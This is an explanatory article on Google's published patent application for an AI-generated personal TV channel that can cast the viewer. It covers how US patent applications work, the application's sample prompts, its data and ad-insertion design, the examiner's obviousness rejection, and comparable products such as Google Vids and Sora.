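# Google's patent application for AI-generated films and shows starring the viewer

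## What was reported, and what a patent application is

My Channel is a proposed personal television channel whose programmes an AI system would generate for a single viewer. The system would draw on what Google knows about that person and could cast them in the lead. The proposal is publicly known only from a US patent application titled "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User", number 2026/0370899 A1. Google filed it on 13 May 2025, and the US Patent and Trademark Office published it on 19 November 2026. An examiner there has issued a final rejection, which Google can still contest. Google has announced no product.

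Google made no statement when the application was published. Patentlyze, a news site that tracks technology companies' patents, noticed it and passed it to 404 Media, a technology news outlet. 404 Media published its report on 23 November, according to *Google's bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star* (Ion, 2026). Blogs and discussion sites picked up the story over the next few days, and by 1 December Vice and The Ankler, a Hollywood trade newsletter, had covered it too. Several of these pieces quote 404 Media or one another, so fewer writers may have read the application itself than the number of articles suggests.

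Google had not answered 404 Media by the time the first report ran. Fike (2026) writes in *Google's Latest AI Idea Is a TV Channel* that the company did not respond to Gizmodo or CNET either. Any account of Google's intentions is therefore an interpretation of the patent application, and patent documents are easy to misread.

Google has applied for a patent, and nobody has granted one, but some headlines say that Google has "patented" the system. Heer (2026) makes this mistake in the title of *Google Patented a 24/7 A.I. Video Stream*, a post that otherwise treats the filing with suspicion. The summary of *Google patenta My Channel* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, says both that Google has patented the system and that the patent was rejected, which cannot both be true. The 404 Media report, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026), gets this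 right in its first sentence but then calls the document "the patent". This common shorthand is probably how the error spreads.

The coverage also calls this one proposal by several names, including "TV channel", "video stream", "feed" and "AI movies". The application's title uses the term "video experiences", and its sample screen offers a crime comedy, a romantic comedy, a science-fiction adventure and an action thriller, any of which could be a film or an episode.

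### How a US patent application works

An application has two main parts, the description and the claims. The description explains the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and usually lists many optional versions. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end, and are the only part that defines what the applicant wants to own.

Patent descriptions are broad because US law does not let an applicant add new matter to an application after the filing date, so a feature missing on that date cannot go into that application's claims later. Drafters therefore write down nearly everything they can think of, including features the company may have no plan to build, and often describe what a system "may" do. The viewer's starring role is an example. It supplied most of the headlines, but Ion notes that it is one option within a broader system.

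An examiner then compares the claims with the prior art, which means everything public before the filing date. The examiner mainly checks whether the claimed invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. Examiners refuse most applications at first. Applicants then argue back or narrow their claims, and the exchange continues until the office allows the claims or the applicant gives up. A granted patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling what the claims cover, normally until 20 years after the filing date. Applicants cannot enforce their claims before the patent is granted. A patent does not require its owner to make anything.

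Since late 2000, the patent office has published most applications promptly after 18 months have passed from the earliest filing date, regardless of the examiner's view of them. An applicant can opt out only by certifying that it will not seek a patent on the same invention in countries that publish applications in the same way.

The 18 months for My Channel ended on Friday 13 November 2026. The office publishes new applications on Thursdays, so this one came out on the next Thursday, 19 November. That schedule fully explains the date, so the timing doesn't hint at a launch. The application describes what people at Google thought worth writing down in the spring of 2025, which is a long time ago in AI video.

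The public also normally sees an application before anyone knows whether it will be granted. The US patent office takes an average of 29.5 months to grant a patent, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. That is almost a year after the usual publication date.

You can quickly tell an application from a patent by the code at the end of its number. "A1" marks a published application, while "B1" or "B2" marks a granted patent. Google holds a patent on a related idea, US12536233B1, "AI-generated content page tailored to a specific user", which was reported by PPC Land, a site covering the advertising trade. Google filed the application in January 2025, and the patent office granted it in January 2026. The patent covers a system that could replace an advertiser's web page with an AI-generated one tailored to the visitor. A headline saying that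 Google had "patented" that system would have been accurate, but it would not have meant that Google was about to launch it.

Publication itself has legal effects. Even if the applicant never gets a patent, a published US application counts as prior art, back to its filing date, against other people who later try to patent the same thing in the United States. If the office grants claims substantially the same as the published ones, the owner can also seek a reasonable royalty from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant while knowing of the application.

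### Why companies file for things they never build

The most obvious reason to apply for a patent is protection. Drafting an application costs little compared with building a television service, and a company that waits until it is sure of a product may find that a rival filed first. Fortune (2015) described patents as a way to lock up an invention for as long as two decades, and named deterrence as a second incentive. A company with many patents can answer a lawsuit with one of its own. Larry Cady, an analyst at the patent-data firm IFI Claims, compared would-be litigants to playground bullies, who leave the big kids alone and go after the small ones.

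The same stock of patents is useful in bargaining, because two companies that might infringe each other's patents can agree to license them to each other and stay out of court. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says it intends to use its patents only "defensively", according to Axios' *Google dominates AI patent applications* (2025). Even a refused application has some defensive value, because it can serve as prior art that makes it harder for a competitor to patent the idea.

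Heer also raises a more mundane possibility, that employees file patent applications to earn bonuses. Technology companies commonly pay such bonuses, but Heer offers no evidence that one motivated this application. The possibility is therefore a reason to be careful about inferring motives, rather than an explanation for the filing.

Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) treats patent filings as an indication of where companies are aiming their research. That seems right for filings taken in bulk. Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI-related patents in 2025, 16% of them on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), and a shift in numbers that large probably reflects a change in the work companies are doing.

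Bulk figures can also mislead. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* ranks the Japanese company SoftBank as the largest owner of generative-AI patent families, a family being the set of filings that cover one invention in different countries. SoftBank had 2,985 families, virtually all filed in 2023, and is unlikely to release a product for each one. A single application is even weaker evidence of a coming product. It shows that someone at Google worked the idea through and that the company thought it was worth the fees. 404 Media goes further, saying that My Channel resembles something many AI companies are already trying to build. Evidence for that claim has to come from what those companies have released.

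### How many applications Google files

A single filing is less notable when a company has many others, and Google has far more than Heer reported. Heer's figure, more than 300 patents assigned to Google and published in 2026 by late November, links to a search for the owner "Google Inc", a name the company gave up in 2017. A form that Google (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court in August gives its present name as Google LLC and its parent as Alphabet. Older records can carry both names. A patent by Lewis and James on recommending "composite" channels, which dates from a June 2017 application, lists Google Inc. as the applicant and Google LLC as the owner.

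A search under Google's old name, Google Inc., misses most of the company's patent and trademark records. In late 2025, the *Alphabet Inc* page on IPqwery, a patent and trademark database, showed 42,322 records under Google LLC and 4,159 under Google Inc.

Monthly counts give a better estimate. IPqwery's *Google LLC* page shows 216 new records in January 2026, 219 in February and 205 in March. That is 640 in one quarter, more than double Heer's figure for almost eleven months, and a pace of roughly 2,500 a year. But about 5% of Google LLC's records are trademarks, and about 22% come from outside the US system. If new records have the same mix as old ones, about 1,900 a year are US patent documents.

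That figure includes both applications and granted patents, so it gives only the order of magnitude of filings. It is consistent with what is known of comparable companies. Apple received 2,722 US patents in 2025, ranking sixth nationally, according to Neowin's *Here's what latest data says about Apple and Google patents*. The US patent office received 393,344 applications that year, according to IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*.

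My Channel therefore joined many other pending applications from Google. In August 2026 IPqwery listed 5,086 pending patent and trademark records for Alphabet and its subsidiaries, and that list cannot include US patent applications still in their 18 months of secrecy. Google also ranked first for AI-related applications, both in the United States and worldwide, in IFI Claims data covering February 2024 to April 2025, Axios reported. The company files a new AI application almost weekly at the very least, and this one stood out for its subject.

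### Language models, video models and digital doubles

Understanding the proposal requires a few AI terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write a plot outline, a script or instructions for another program. A video model produces moving pictures, often with sound, from text, images or other video.

People steer either kind with a prompt, the instructions they give it. HotHardware's *Google TV Adds New Gemini‑Powered Tools To Create, Search, and Stream* describes a viewer using a spoken prompt to ask the television to show a grandfather strolling on a beach with the viewer's mother. Veo, Google's video model, then makes a short clip of the scene.

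The application contains a sample prompt, which Slashdot reproduces from 404 Media's report. Its central instruction is "Generate a customized video for a user where the user will play the protagonist." The rest ties the video to the viewer's preferences, ranked from more to less preferred. 404 Media calls this a prompt for a large language model, but it opens by addressing a "customized video generating model". The two kinds of model often work in sequence, with a language model writing a detailed prompt and a video model generating the scene from it. Newer systems can handle text and video together.

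A digital double is a synthetic copy of a real person's face, body or voice that can serve as a character. *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing* (Barmack, 2026) illustrates the idea with the *Black Mirror* episode in which a streaming service turns an ordinary woman's life into a hit series starring her double. YouTube, which Google owns, already offers a more limited version. According to Google's *Your data and using AI features on YouTube*, users can record themselves to create an avatar and then generate new content with it, and the company may use the recordings to check that a real person is giving permission.

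The application also describes a system that could take the viewer's face from photos or videos and the voice from stored speech, possibly including things the viewer once said to a TV assistant. As Ion observes, agreeing to let a fictional character use your voice is a separate decision from speaking a command into a remote control.

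## What the application says the system would do

The system in Google's application would collect information about a viewer, write it into a prompt, and send the prompt to a video model. The finished video would appear in the viewer's channel with at least one advertisement, added by an advertising server. What the viewer watched afterward would affect later videos. The prompt would specify the viewer's starring role, and the other steps could work without that role.

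Streaming services already collect much the same information to decide which existing programme to recommend, but My Channel would use it to make a new one. *谷歌正在打造一台“AI红果机”，把你的生活拍成24小时播放的爆款剧* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing from 凤凰网, describes this as a move from recommending content to producing it. It also reproduces a drawing of the equipment that would link a living room to AI servers. The servers would therefore do the heavy computation, and the television would mostly display the result.

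### What the system would know about the viewer

The main inputs are demographic data and the person's viewing history, according to 404 Media. The reporter presumes that the history would come from YouTube, which is a sensible guess but not a quotation from the filing. 凤凰网 adds a personal profile and preferred genres, and Barmack adds location and language.

The subheading of IBTimes UK's *Google Files Patent for AI TV Channel That Clones Your Face* (2026) lists three possible sources for this kind of background information: IP addresses, device language settings and GPS coordinates. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, usually reveals the viewer's country and often the city, while GPS coordinates can place someone within a few metres. Few televisions contain a GPS receiver, so the coordinates would probably have to come from a phone.

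The application is drafted broadly, so its mention of GPS is weak evidence that Google thinks the system needs it. The IP address and language setting would be enough to set a story in the viewer's home city or write the dialogue in Hindi, and knowing the viewer's street seems unlikely to improve a comedy.

The system would also use the day and hour of viewing to keep a user's different tastes apart. Barmack quotes an example from the filing in which a user watches children's films on Friday nights and films for adults on Saturday nights. A single ranking of that person's favourites would mix the two, and might put a cartoon animal into a Saturday thriller.

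The same example shows a difficulty with televisions, which several people often share. A household with this pattern may well include a parent who watches with the children on Fridays and without them on Saturdays. The viewing record shows what the television played but not who was watching. Mistaking one family member for another matters little for ordinary recommendations, but a system that also casts the viewer has to decide which of them is "the user".

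The system can also add information about the wider world to the prompt. ifeng.com (凤凰网) shows a drawing in which it adds real-world events. A video model is trained on material collected before its release, so it has no information about last night's match unless that is supplied. Adding events to the prompt is a simple way to make a programme topical without retraining the model.

### The sample prompt

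The prompt that 404 Media quotes from the filing is short and mostly a template. It contains an instruction to cast the user as the protagonist, followed by three named fields that the system would fill in for each viewer before sending the prompt.

| Field | What the model should do with it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `user_profile` | Give the video characteristics based on it | Which characteristics, and how strongly they should show |
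| `top_watches` | Follow the style and format of these programmes | How to combine programmes with very different formats |
| `preferred_genres` | Stay within these genres, with a customized narrative | Whether to blend several genres or choose one |

Only `top_watches` and `preferred_genres` are ranked by preference. The profile isn't ranked, presumably because an age or a language isn't a preference.

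For example, the viewer might be a 40-year-old nurse in Manchester who watches a baking contest most and a detective series second, and who prefers comedy to crime. The prompt would then specify a mostly comic video that stars her and has the look and structure of a baking contest. The model might produce a contest in which somebody steals the winning cake and the nurse works out who did it. If her preferences were reversed, it might instead produce a detective episode set in a bakery.

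The prompt ranks the programmes in words, without weights, so whether the first counts more than the second, and by how much, depends on how well the model follows instructions. The system would also need a rule for building the list, and the prompt doesn't include one. Hours watched, repeat viewings and programmes finished could each produce a different favourite.

The narrative must be customized, meaning the model is supposed to borrow the style, format and genre of things the viewer already likes but tell a different story. Without that requirement, the easiest way to satisfy the other instructions would be to imitate an episode the viewer had already seen.

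This prompt requires the viewer to be the star. 404 Media also quotes a phrase that makes the viewer the protagonist "for the whole video", which would rule out a brief cameo. Without the starring instruction, the three fields would still produce a video shaped by the viewer's profile, favourite programmes and genres.

The prompt omits details that a producer would want to settle before filming, including the running time, picture quality, budget and plot. It also has no supporting cast, although a romantic comedy needs at least one other person. The model or another part of the system would have to supply these characters. The prompt contains very little detail for a two-hour film. It makes more sense as a template that shows an examiner how personal data could reach a video model, or as the first stage of a process in which a language model expands a brief request into a full script.

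One of the more dramatic descriptions of My Channel goes beyond what the prompt specifies. Barmack describes a channel that learns which actors someone likes and which storylines keep that person watching. The prompt has no field for either, though a broad enough `user_profile` could hold both, and a list of favourite programmes gives some indirect information about them. The scenario is compatible with the prompt, but it is an extrapolation, and Barmack presents it as something to imagine.

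### From cricket highlights to a scene

In a second example from the filing, quoted by 404 Media, a user has recently watched cricket highlights featuring a "Player 1". The system responds with a prompt for a similar video that draws on the Cricket World Cup and the player's recent performance. The prompt suggests putting the user in the stands, "cheering for India", or in some kind of encounter with the player.

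Getting from the viewing record to that scene takes several steps:

1. The system finds the highlights in the user's recent viewing and identifies the player in them.
2. It looks up facts that the highlights may not contain, such as the fact that a World Cup is under way and how the player has been doing.
3. It writes those facts into a prompt and adds the user's name.
4. The video model chooses a scene that fits, and generates it with the user's likeness in the crowd or beside the player.

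The filing gives the starting point and the prompt. The other steps are the ones a working system would need to connect them.

The cricket prompt is looser than the one with the three fields. Its suggestion begins with "Perhaps" and offers a choice between two scenes, in one of which the user is only a spectator in the crowd. The system might have a language model write such suggestions for each viewer, since no fixed template could cover every sport and every player.

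To show the viewer cheering for India, the system would also have to guess which team they support. Someone who watches highlights of an Indian batter may well support India, but could also be a Pakistani fan who admires good batting. The viewer's location and language would improve the guess but not make it certain. An ordinary recommendation system can offer a clip of a player without attributing an opinion to the viewer, whereas a generated scene would show the viewer cheering for a particular team.

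"Player 1" is a placeholder, but the example only makes sense if it stands for a real cricketer, and a scene in which the user meets that cricketer would need a recognisable likeness. The quoted prompt doesn't mention the player's permission. My Channel therefore raises a question of consent for anyone famous enough to turn up in a viewing history, as well as for the viewer, who might at least have agreed to something when setting up the service.

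### The viewer's face and voice

凤凰网 reports that the system could use the viewer's photos, videos and voice recordings to generate a digital double and lines for it to speak. Current video models usually take a person's likeness from one or more pictures supplied with the prompt, and are meant to keep the face the same from shot to shot as the angle and lighting change. Video helps because it shows the face from several sides and in motion. A separate speech model often generates the voice from the written lines and a sample of the person talking.

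The voice sample is the most contentious part of the filing. Barmack reports that the system would store what people say to their television's voice assistant, whether they speak through the remote, a phone or a smart speaker. The stated purpose is "generating customized media content," which Barmack takes to mean that spoken commands would be used to synthesize the viewer's voice.

That translation goes slightly beyond the quoted phrase, which covers using either the sound or the meaning of a stored command to help generate a video. If someone says "find me something funny with dogs", the system could use the recording to copy the person's voice. Or it could transcribe the request, discard the audio, and note that this viewer likes dogs.

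Barmack's reading is still natural, because the filing describes giving the lead character the viewer's voice, and viewers are most likely to have already spoken to the system through a television assistant. The filing seems to allow for using everyday commands to build a synthetic voice. It would be too strong to say that every command would be used this way, or that Google does this now.

Google's patent applications often include a standard paragraph saying that users may be able to control whether a system collects their information, and that the system may remove identifying details or record a location only by city. Neither 404 Media nor 凤凰网 mentions any such controls for My Channel.

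Even when an application contains that paragraph, it offers limited reassurance. It describes an option that a product could have, in the same permissive language as the features that alarmed people, and it doesn't bind the company. Removing identifying details would also be harder here than in a system that recommends films to an anonymous profile, because making a convincing double of someone requires keeping a likeness of that person's face.

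### The channel and its advertisements

The application's sample screen shows four programmes, including a crime caper and an action thriller, all starring a viewer named John, 404 Media reports. The line-up looks like what the sample prompt would produce if the system ran it several times with a different entry from `preferred_genres` each time.

The filing may well cover both a continuous stream and a menu of programs to choose from. Barmack lists a continuous stream of personalized programming among the system's capabilities, and press accounts often call My Channel a 24-hour channel, which suggests a broadcast that the viewer can only join or leave. But the drawing that Barmack reproduces is closer to the home screen of a streaming service. The Ankler's caption for it describes a viewer picking from a line-up that the system could generate and regenerate on demand.

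A continuous stream needs the next programme to be ready when the last one ends, so the system has to generate videos that nobody has requested. With a menu, the system could either make all four of John's videos in advance, though he may never open three of them, or show titles and pictures first and generate a video only after he chooses. The second option wastes less, but John has to wait unless the model can produce video as fast as people watch it.

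The channel would connect to an advertising server containing an "advertising stitcher", which would produce an updated version of the video by "inserting at least one advertisement" into it, according to the application's wording as quoted by 404 Media. Stitching is an established streaming technique in which a service cuts a programme into segments a few seconds long, places the segments of an advertisement between them, and sends everything to the viewer as one stream. This makes the advertisements harder to block because the television can't easily distinguish them from the programme.

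This is the most conventional part of the proposal. In the quoted sentence, the customized video already exists, and the stitcher then adds an advertisement to it. *Google files patent to clone your face and voice on TV* (Anifowose, 2026) refers to shows with "built-in ads", which could suggest that characters promote products within the story. A video model could write products into the story, but that would be a different method and wouldn't need a stitcher.

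Both 404 Media and 凤凰网 say that the advertisements would be personalized, but the application's sentence about the stitcher requires only that there be at least one advertisement. The two outlets are probably right about what would happen in practice. Advertising servers routinely choose advertisements using data about the viewer, and it would be odd for Google to build a channel for one person and then show that person the same advertisements as everyone else. But this is an inference from how Google makes its money.

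After the video plays, the viewer's behaviour becomes new data. Barmack describes a stream that adjusts to it, and 凤凰网 notes that each viewing could inform the next round of generation. For example, if John from the sample prompt finishes the crime caper but abandons the romance, crime might move up in `preferred_genres` and the next batch of videos might contain more of it.

If the system counts its own videos as part of John's viewing record, the range of videos it makes could narrow quickly. A generated caper could enter `top_watches`, and the next video would follow the style of an imitation of John's favourites. If the system leaves its own videos out, it would base its picture of John's taste only on programmes made for other people, and it couldn't adjust when one of its own videos failed. A designer would probably want some mixture of the two.

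### What Google is asking to own

All of this comes from the application's description, but Google would own only what the claims cover. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim adds a feature to an earlier claim. A competitor has to do everything in a claim to infringe it, so each added feature makes the claim narrower and easier to avoid.

The scope of any patent would depend partly on whether the independent claims require the viewer to star in the video. If an independent claim covers only generating a video from a viewer's data and inserting an advertisement, it could cover a rival service that never shows the viewer's face. If it also requires the viewer to be the protagonist, the rival can avoid it by casting a real or invented actor instead. Applicants often put a striking feature like this in a dependent claim, as a fallback if the examiner rejects the broader version.

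Neither 404 Media nor 凤凰网 quotes a passage that it identifies as a claim. The best available clue to what the claims cover is the examiner's reasoning. According to Barmack's summary, the examiner found that the claims merely combined ideas from earlier patents on AI-customized video, personalized recommendations and advertisement insertion. An examiner who rejects a claim for obviousness has to account for each of its elements, so if the examiner needed an earlier patent on inserting advertisements, at least one claim very probably includes inserting them. The stitcher sentence also suggests this, because "at least one advertisement" is how patent lawyers write claims, although they often repeat the same wording in the description.

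That summary mentions neither casting the viewer nor copying the viewer's voice. This is modest evidence that they aren't central to what Google wants to patent, but the patent could still cover them, because "AI-customized video" is broad enough to include a video with the viewer in it. It is equally uncertain whether the patent would cover personalized advertisements, since a claim to inserting an advertisement need not include how the system chose it. Anifowose and IBTimes UK both reported in headlines that Google filed for a patent on a system that clones people's faces and voices. The filing does describe one, but the legal right Google is seeking may have more to do with the sequence of viewer data, generated video and advertisement.

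## What the patent examiner found

The examiner rejected Google's claims as a combination of earlier patents on AI-customized video, personalized recommendations and advertisement insertion. Google has until March to amend or appeal, according to Barmack. Fike credits the news to The Next Web, a technology news site. The Slovenian computer magazine Monitor had already reported on 26 November, in a short item titled *Google bi ustvarjal filme, v katerih bi igrali glavno vlogo mi*, that the application had failed at this stage.

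None of the three gives the date of the rejection, but the March deadline allows a good estimate. An applicant normally has three months to answer a final rejection, and can pay to extend that to six. Six months from the mailing date is the absolute limit, according to the standard wording in another applicant's final rejection on Prosecution Insights, a site that collects data on patent examination. Google's rejection was in the news by late November, more than three months before March, so the March deadline is probably the six-month limit. That would mean the office mailed the rejection in September 2026, about two months before it published the application.

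An examiner can issue a final rejection only after at least one earlier rejection. Google must have replied to the earlier one, since an application lapses if the applicant doesn't reply, and it may have changed its claims in the process. The patent office normally publishes claims as first filed, so the examiner may have rejected a later, narrower version than the one reporters could read in November.

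### How the obviousness test works

In patent law, "obvious" means obvious to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill in the field who knows all of the relevant prior art. Most people take the word to mean something that everyone can see, as McDavit (2026) points out in *The 'Captain Obvious' Approach*. An idea can surprise newspaper readers and still be obvious in the legal sense, so the surprised tone of the press coverage is not evidence that the examiner was wrong.

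The US Supreme Court set out the basic steps for judging obviousness in *Graham v. John Deere* in 1966. The examiner works out what the prior art contained, how the claim differs from it, and how much skill an ordinary person in the field had. The examiner then decides whether the claim as a whole would have been obvious to that person just before the filing date. For My Channel that date is 13 May 2025, so later products don't count.

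Nearly every invention combines known parts, and an examiner can't refuse a claim just by finding each part in an earlier document. The examiner also needs a reason why a skilled person would have combined the parts, and grounds for expecting the result to work. The Supreme Court made such a reason easier to establish in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). The reason doesn't have to appear in an earlier patent, and an examiner can rely on common sense or market demand. If each familiar part keeps its usual function, the combination is likely to be obvious.

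An applicant can respond that combining the parts produces an unexpected result, or that earlier documents discouraged combining them. Evidence of commercial success or of others' failed attempts can also help. Google has no My Channel sales, so it would have to rely mostly on technical arguments.

### Applying the test to My Channel

Barmack doesn't give the earlier patents' numbers or owners. Those details belong in the examiner's written decisions, which the patent office posts online once it has published an application. The table below matches the three groups of patents with the elements the main claim probably contains. The last column is a reconstruction of how an examiner would usually argue, and doesn't come from the decision.

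| Probable element of the main claim | Earlier patents the examiner relied on | Probable reason for combining |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model generates a customized video | AI-customized video | None needed, since this is the starting point |
| The system uses data about the viewer to decide what the video should be like | Personalized recommendations | People are more likely to watch a video that suits their tastes |
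| A server inserts at least one advertisement | Advertisement insertion | Advertising pays for the service |

The examiner's case looks strongest on advertising. A stitcher does the same job whether a film crew or a video model made the programme, so it's hard to see what unexpected result Google could claim from using one on AI-generated programmes.

Google has more room to argue about its use of the viewer's data. It could say that a patent on ranking existing films doesn't teach anyone to write a prompt for a video model. That argument is weak if the system in the earlier patent on AI-customized video already adapted videos to facts about a particular person, since using that person's viewing history as well would be a small step. Google has a better case if the system only followed typed requests, though perhaps still not a winning one, because by May 2025 engineers were routinely adding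 personal data to prompts for language models.

The personal channel itself is an old idea. One of Google's own patents, *Generating a stream of content for a channel* (Datar, Kosslyn and colleagues, 2015; number 8,996,629), describes software that sorts new items from many sources and chooses a channel category for a user, based on past trends or the user's activity. *Customization of media play* (Bakare and Gill, 2014; number 8,875,184), a similar patent that Amazon obtained a few months earlier, describes online video channels that viewers define for themselves.

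These two patents are only examples of the prior art, and the examiner may not have used either. Both are about delivering content to a personal channel, and neither abstract mentions generating new programmes with AI. A system like Google's 2015 one could fill John's channel with crime comedies, but only ones that somebody else had already made. By 2025 the main thing left for Google to claim was generating the programmes, and the examiner found an earlier patent for that too.

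### What Google can do before the deadline

A "final" rejection means that Google no longer has a right to keep amending its claims in the ordinary exchange with the examiner. In another case, available in the legal records database Docket Alarm, an examiner told the applicant that "prosecution generally ends with the final rejection" and offered further interviews only for compelling evidence. Google still has several ways to continue.

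Google can send the examiner an amendment or a new argument and ask the examiner to reconsider. This works best for small changes, because the examiner can decline to consider an amendment that would require a new search. If it fails, the examiner sends a brief notice called an advisory action, and the six-month limit does not change.

A company that still wants the patent more often files a request for continued examination. Google would pay a fee, and the examiner would have to consider its new claims. Google couldn't add anything that was missing from the application in May 2025, but it could change the main claim to require the viewer to be the star, or add another feature from the description. Monitor mentions drawing on news and social media, connecting to other streaming services to learn more about the viewer's taste, and generating films in real time on Google's servers.

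Any such addition would narrow the claim, and the examiner could still find the added feature in another earlier patent. Some additions would hardly help. For example, Ion notes that the application describes possible controls over what personal information the system collects, but such controls were common long before 2025.

An applicant can request continued examination repeatedly. In February 2018, Comcast, the American cable company, filed a patent application on delivering content to several devices. By April 2026, the application had reached its fourteenth office action (a formal letter from the examiner), according to Prosecution Insights' *Coordinated Multiple-Device Content Delivery* (2026). That letter was a final rejection for obviousness.

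Google could instead appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office. The board would normally decide whether the examiner was right about the claims as they stand, so an appeal makes more sense if Google thinks the examiner misread the earlier patents than if the claims are too broad. If Google loses there, it can appeal to the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases.

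Google has appealed a board decision to the Federal Circuit before, on a different application. In *In re Google LLC* (2025), the court upheld the board without writing an opinion. The docket number dates from 2023 and the judgment from February 2025, so the court stage alone took more than a year.

Google can also do nothing, in which case the office will treat the application as abandoned. That wouldn't necessarily mean the company had lost interest, because the owner of a pending application can file a second one, called a continuation, with the same description and different claims, and keep the original filing date. A request for continued examination wouldn't be much of a sign that a product is coming either, because the fee is trivial for a company of Google's size.

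### The chances of a patent after a final rejection

Google's video applications often reach this point. Two others were under final rejection for obviousness in April 2026, both at their second office action. One, filed in July 2024, covers detecting when people in a video mention channel memberships. Its examiner had allowed 295 of 435 completed applications (68%), according to Prosecution Insights' *Systems and Methods for Detecting Channel Memberships Mentions Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other, filed in September 2024, covers making support videos from existing ones. Its examiner had allowed 355 of 604 (59%), according to Prosecution Insights' *Automatic Generation of Support Video from Source Video* (2026).

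These are commercial figures, and they cover all the applications the two examiners had completed, including those that never received a final rejection. The rate after a final rejection is probably lower, because examiners have allowed many of the easiest cases by then. But applicants also abandon some of the weakest cases early, which raises the rate among those that remain. My Channel's examiner may also be stricter or more lenient than either of these two.

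The same pages give much higher rates for cases in which the applicant had an interview with the examiner, at 98% for the first examiner and 78% for the second. Interviews probably help, since the applicant can learn which change would be enough. But applicants may be more likely to ask for one when agreement is already close, so the gap may overstate how much an interview would help Google.

If Google keeps paying and narrowing its claims, its odds of eventually getting some patent seem roughly even, though this is a loose estimate and the patent could be much narrower than the system in the headlines. The claims in their present form have worse odds, because an examiner has already considered Google's reply and rejected them again.

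### Why the decision doesn't settle whether My Channel will exist

The rejection is fairly good evidence that earlier documents had described the main parts of My Channel, but much weaker evidence that anyone had built such a channel. An earlier patent counts as prior art for what it describes, even if its owner never made the thing. Examiners don't normally ask for a working model either, so this one didn't need to watch a generated film or check that the lead actor's face stayed the same from one scene to the next.

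Google could also launch the My Channel service without a patent, but it couldn't use these claims to stop Amazon or Netflix from offering the same thing. The refusal might slightly reduce the idea's commercial appeal, though Google would still have other advantages, such as owning both YouTube and a video model.

A granted patent could also be invalidated later. The patent office granted claims in a patent owned by Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, but its appeal board later found them obvious and therefore invalid. The Federal Circuit upheld that decision on 14 August 2026, according to *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Finding Against Nielsen Audience Measurement Patent* (Esfandiari, 2026). A competitor could challenge a My Channel patent in the same way, using the patents the examiner has already found or better ones.

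A granted patent would not give Google permission to run the service. Laws on privacy and on the use of people's faces and voices would still apply, as would other companies' patents. For example, if Google patented generating a personal video and adding advertisements to it, but another company held a valid patent on the method of adding them, Google would need a licence from that company or a different method. Before a launch, Google's lawyers would have to check any patents cited in the rejection that belong to other companies and are still in force, whatever happens in March.

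## Services that already put users into AI video

Google and several other companies already offer parts of what the application describes. Their services give some idea of what people do when they can put themselves into AI video and how long they keep doing it.

### Google's own products

The Google TV feature that makes a short clip from a spoken prompt dates from 29 April 2026. *Enjoy new ways to create, search and stream on Google TV* (DelGaudio and Chaula, 2026), published that day, suggests using it to make a grandfather moonwalk in space. Google's video model, Veo, can also add movement to an existing picture, and its image model, Nano Banana, can alter family photos. The tools came first to TCL televisions in the United States.

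That is much of what My Channel would need: a television, a video model and pictures of the family. But a video is made only when somebody asks for one, and it reflects the viewer's tastes only as far as the request does. Someone who asks for a video of their grandfather moonwalking will get one whether they usually watch crime dramas or comedies.

Consent is informal here, since the person speaking chooses the relative and the ridiculous outfit, and the relative may not be in the room. This matters little for a family joke, but My Channel would have the same problem whenever a story included the viewer's husband or best friend.

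In the same announcement, Google said it would add a "Short videos for you" row to the home page of Google TV devices in the US that summer. Google fills this row without users having to ask, but it uses videos that other people have uploaded, starting with YouTube Shorts.

YouTube's custom feeds, which began reaching US users on 27 May 2026, are closer to a personal channel. A user types what they want to watch, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and YouTube assembles a matching feed. YouTube explains on its help page that the feed is private, each user can have one at a time, and the prompt expires after 30 days without use. Users must have search and watch history turned on, according to Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026).

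A custom feed only selects existing videos, whose creators earn money from them as usual. A generated programme would have no outside creator to pay, so Google could keep more of the advertising revenue from My Channel, but it would have to pay to make every programme.

Google also has several ways to make a digital double. YouTube promised in *From the CEO* (2026) that users would be able to make Shorts with their own likeness that year, and its help pages now describe the avatar feature mentioned earlier. According to the letter, an average of more than a million channels a day used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025. That figure covers all of those tools and predates the likeness feature, so it doesn't show how many people want to see themselves on screen.

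The easiest way for users to put themselves into AI video is now Google Vids, a video editor meant mainly for workplace uses such as presenting project updates. Creating a personal avatar there once required a long process in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but since early November a photo has been enough, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*. On 17 November Google began letting everyone create one for free from a selfie and a short voice recording, according to gen-ai.news' *Anyone can create a personal avatar of themselves in Google Vids* (2026). When the patent office published the My Channel application two days later, the part that alarmed people most, putting a user's likeness into AI video, was already available for free in Vids.

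A Vids avatar reads a script to the camera, which is much simpler than playing the hero of an action thriller. Consent is also clearer in Vids than in the application, because a Vids user supplies the selfie and the recording to make the avatar, while My Channel might use something the viewer once said to a television. YouTube is extending its likeness detection, which helps people find AI copies of themselves, to phones and later to voices, according to Stout in *Made on YouTube 2026*.

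### Sora's six months

OpenAI's Sora app was the largest public trial of AI videos starring their users. It launched on 30 September 2025 with a new video model that could also produce matching dialogue and sound effects (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Users wrote prompts, scanned their faces to appear in the results, remixed other people's videos and posted to a shared vertical feed (EcomCrew, *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch*).

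OpenAI first called these likenesses "cameos" and renamed them "characters" after legal challenges. To create one, a user briefly recorded their face and voice, which also helped OpenAI check that the person was real. The user decided who else could put them in a video, and could later withdraw permission or remove videos they appeared in.

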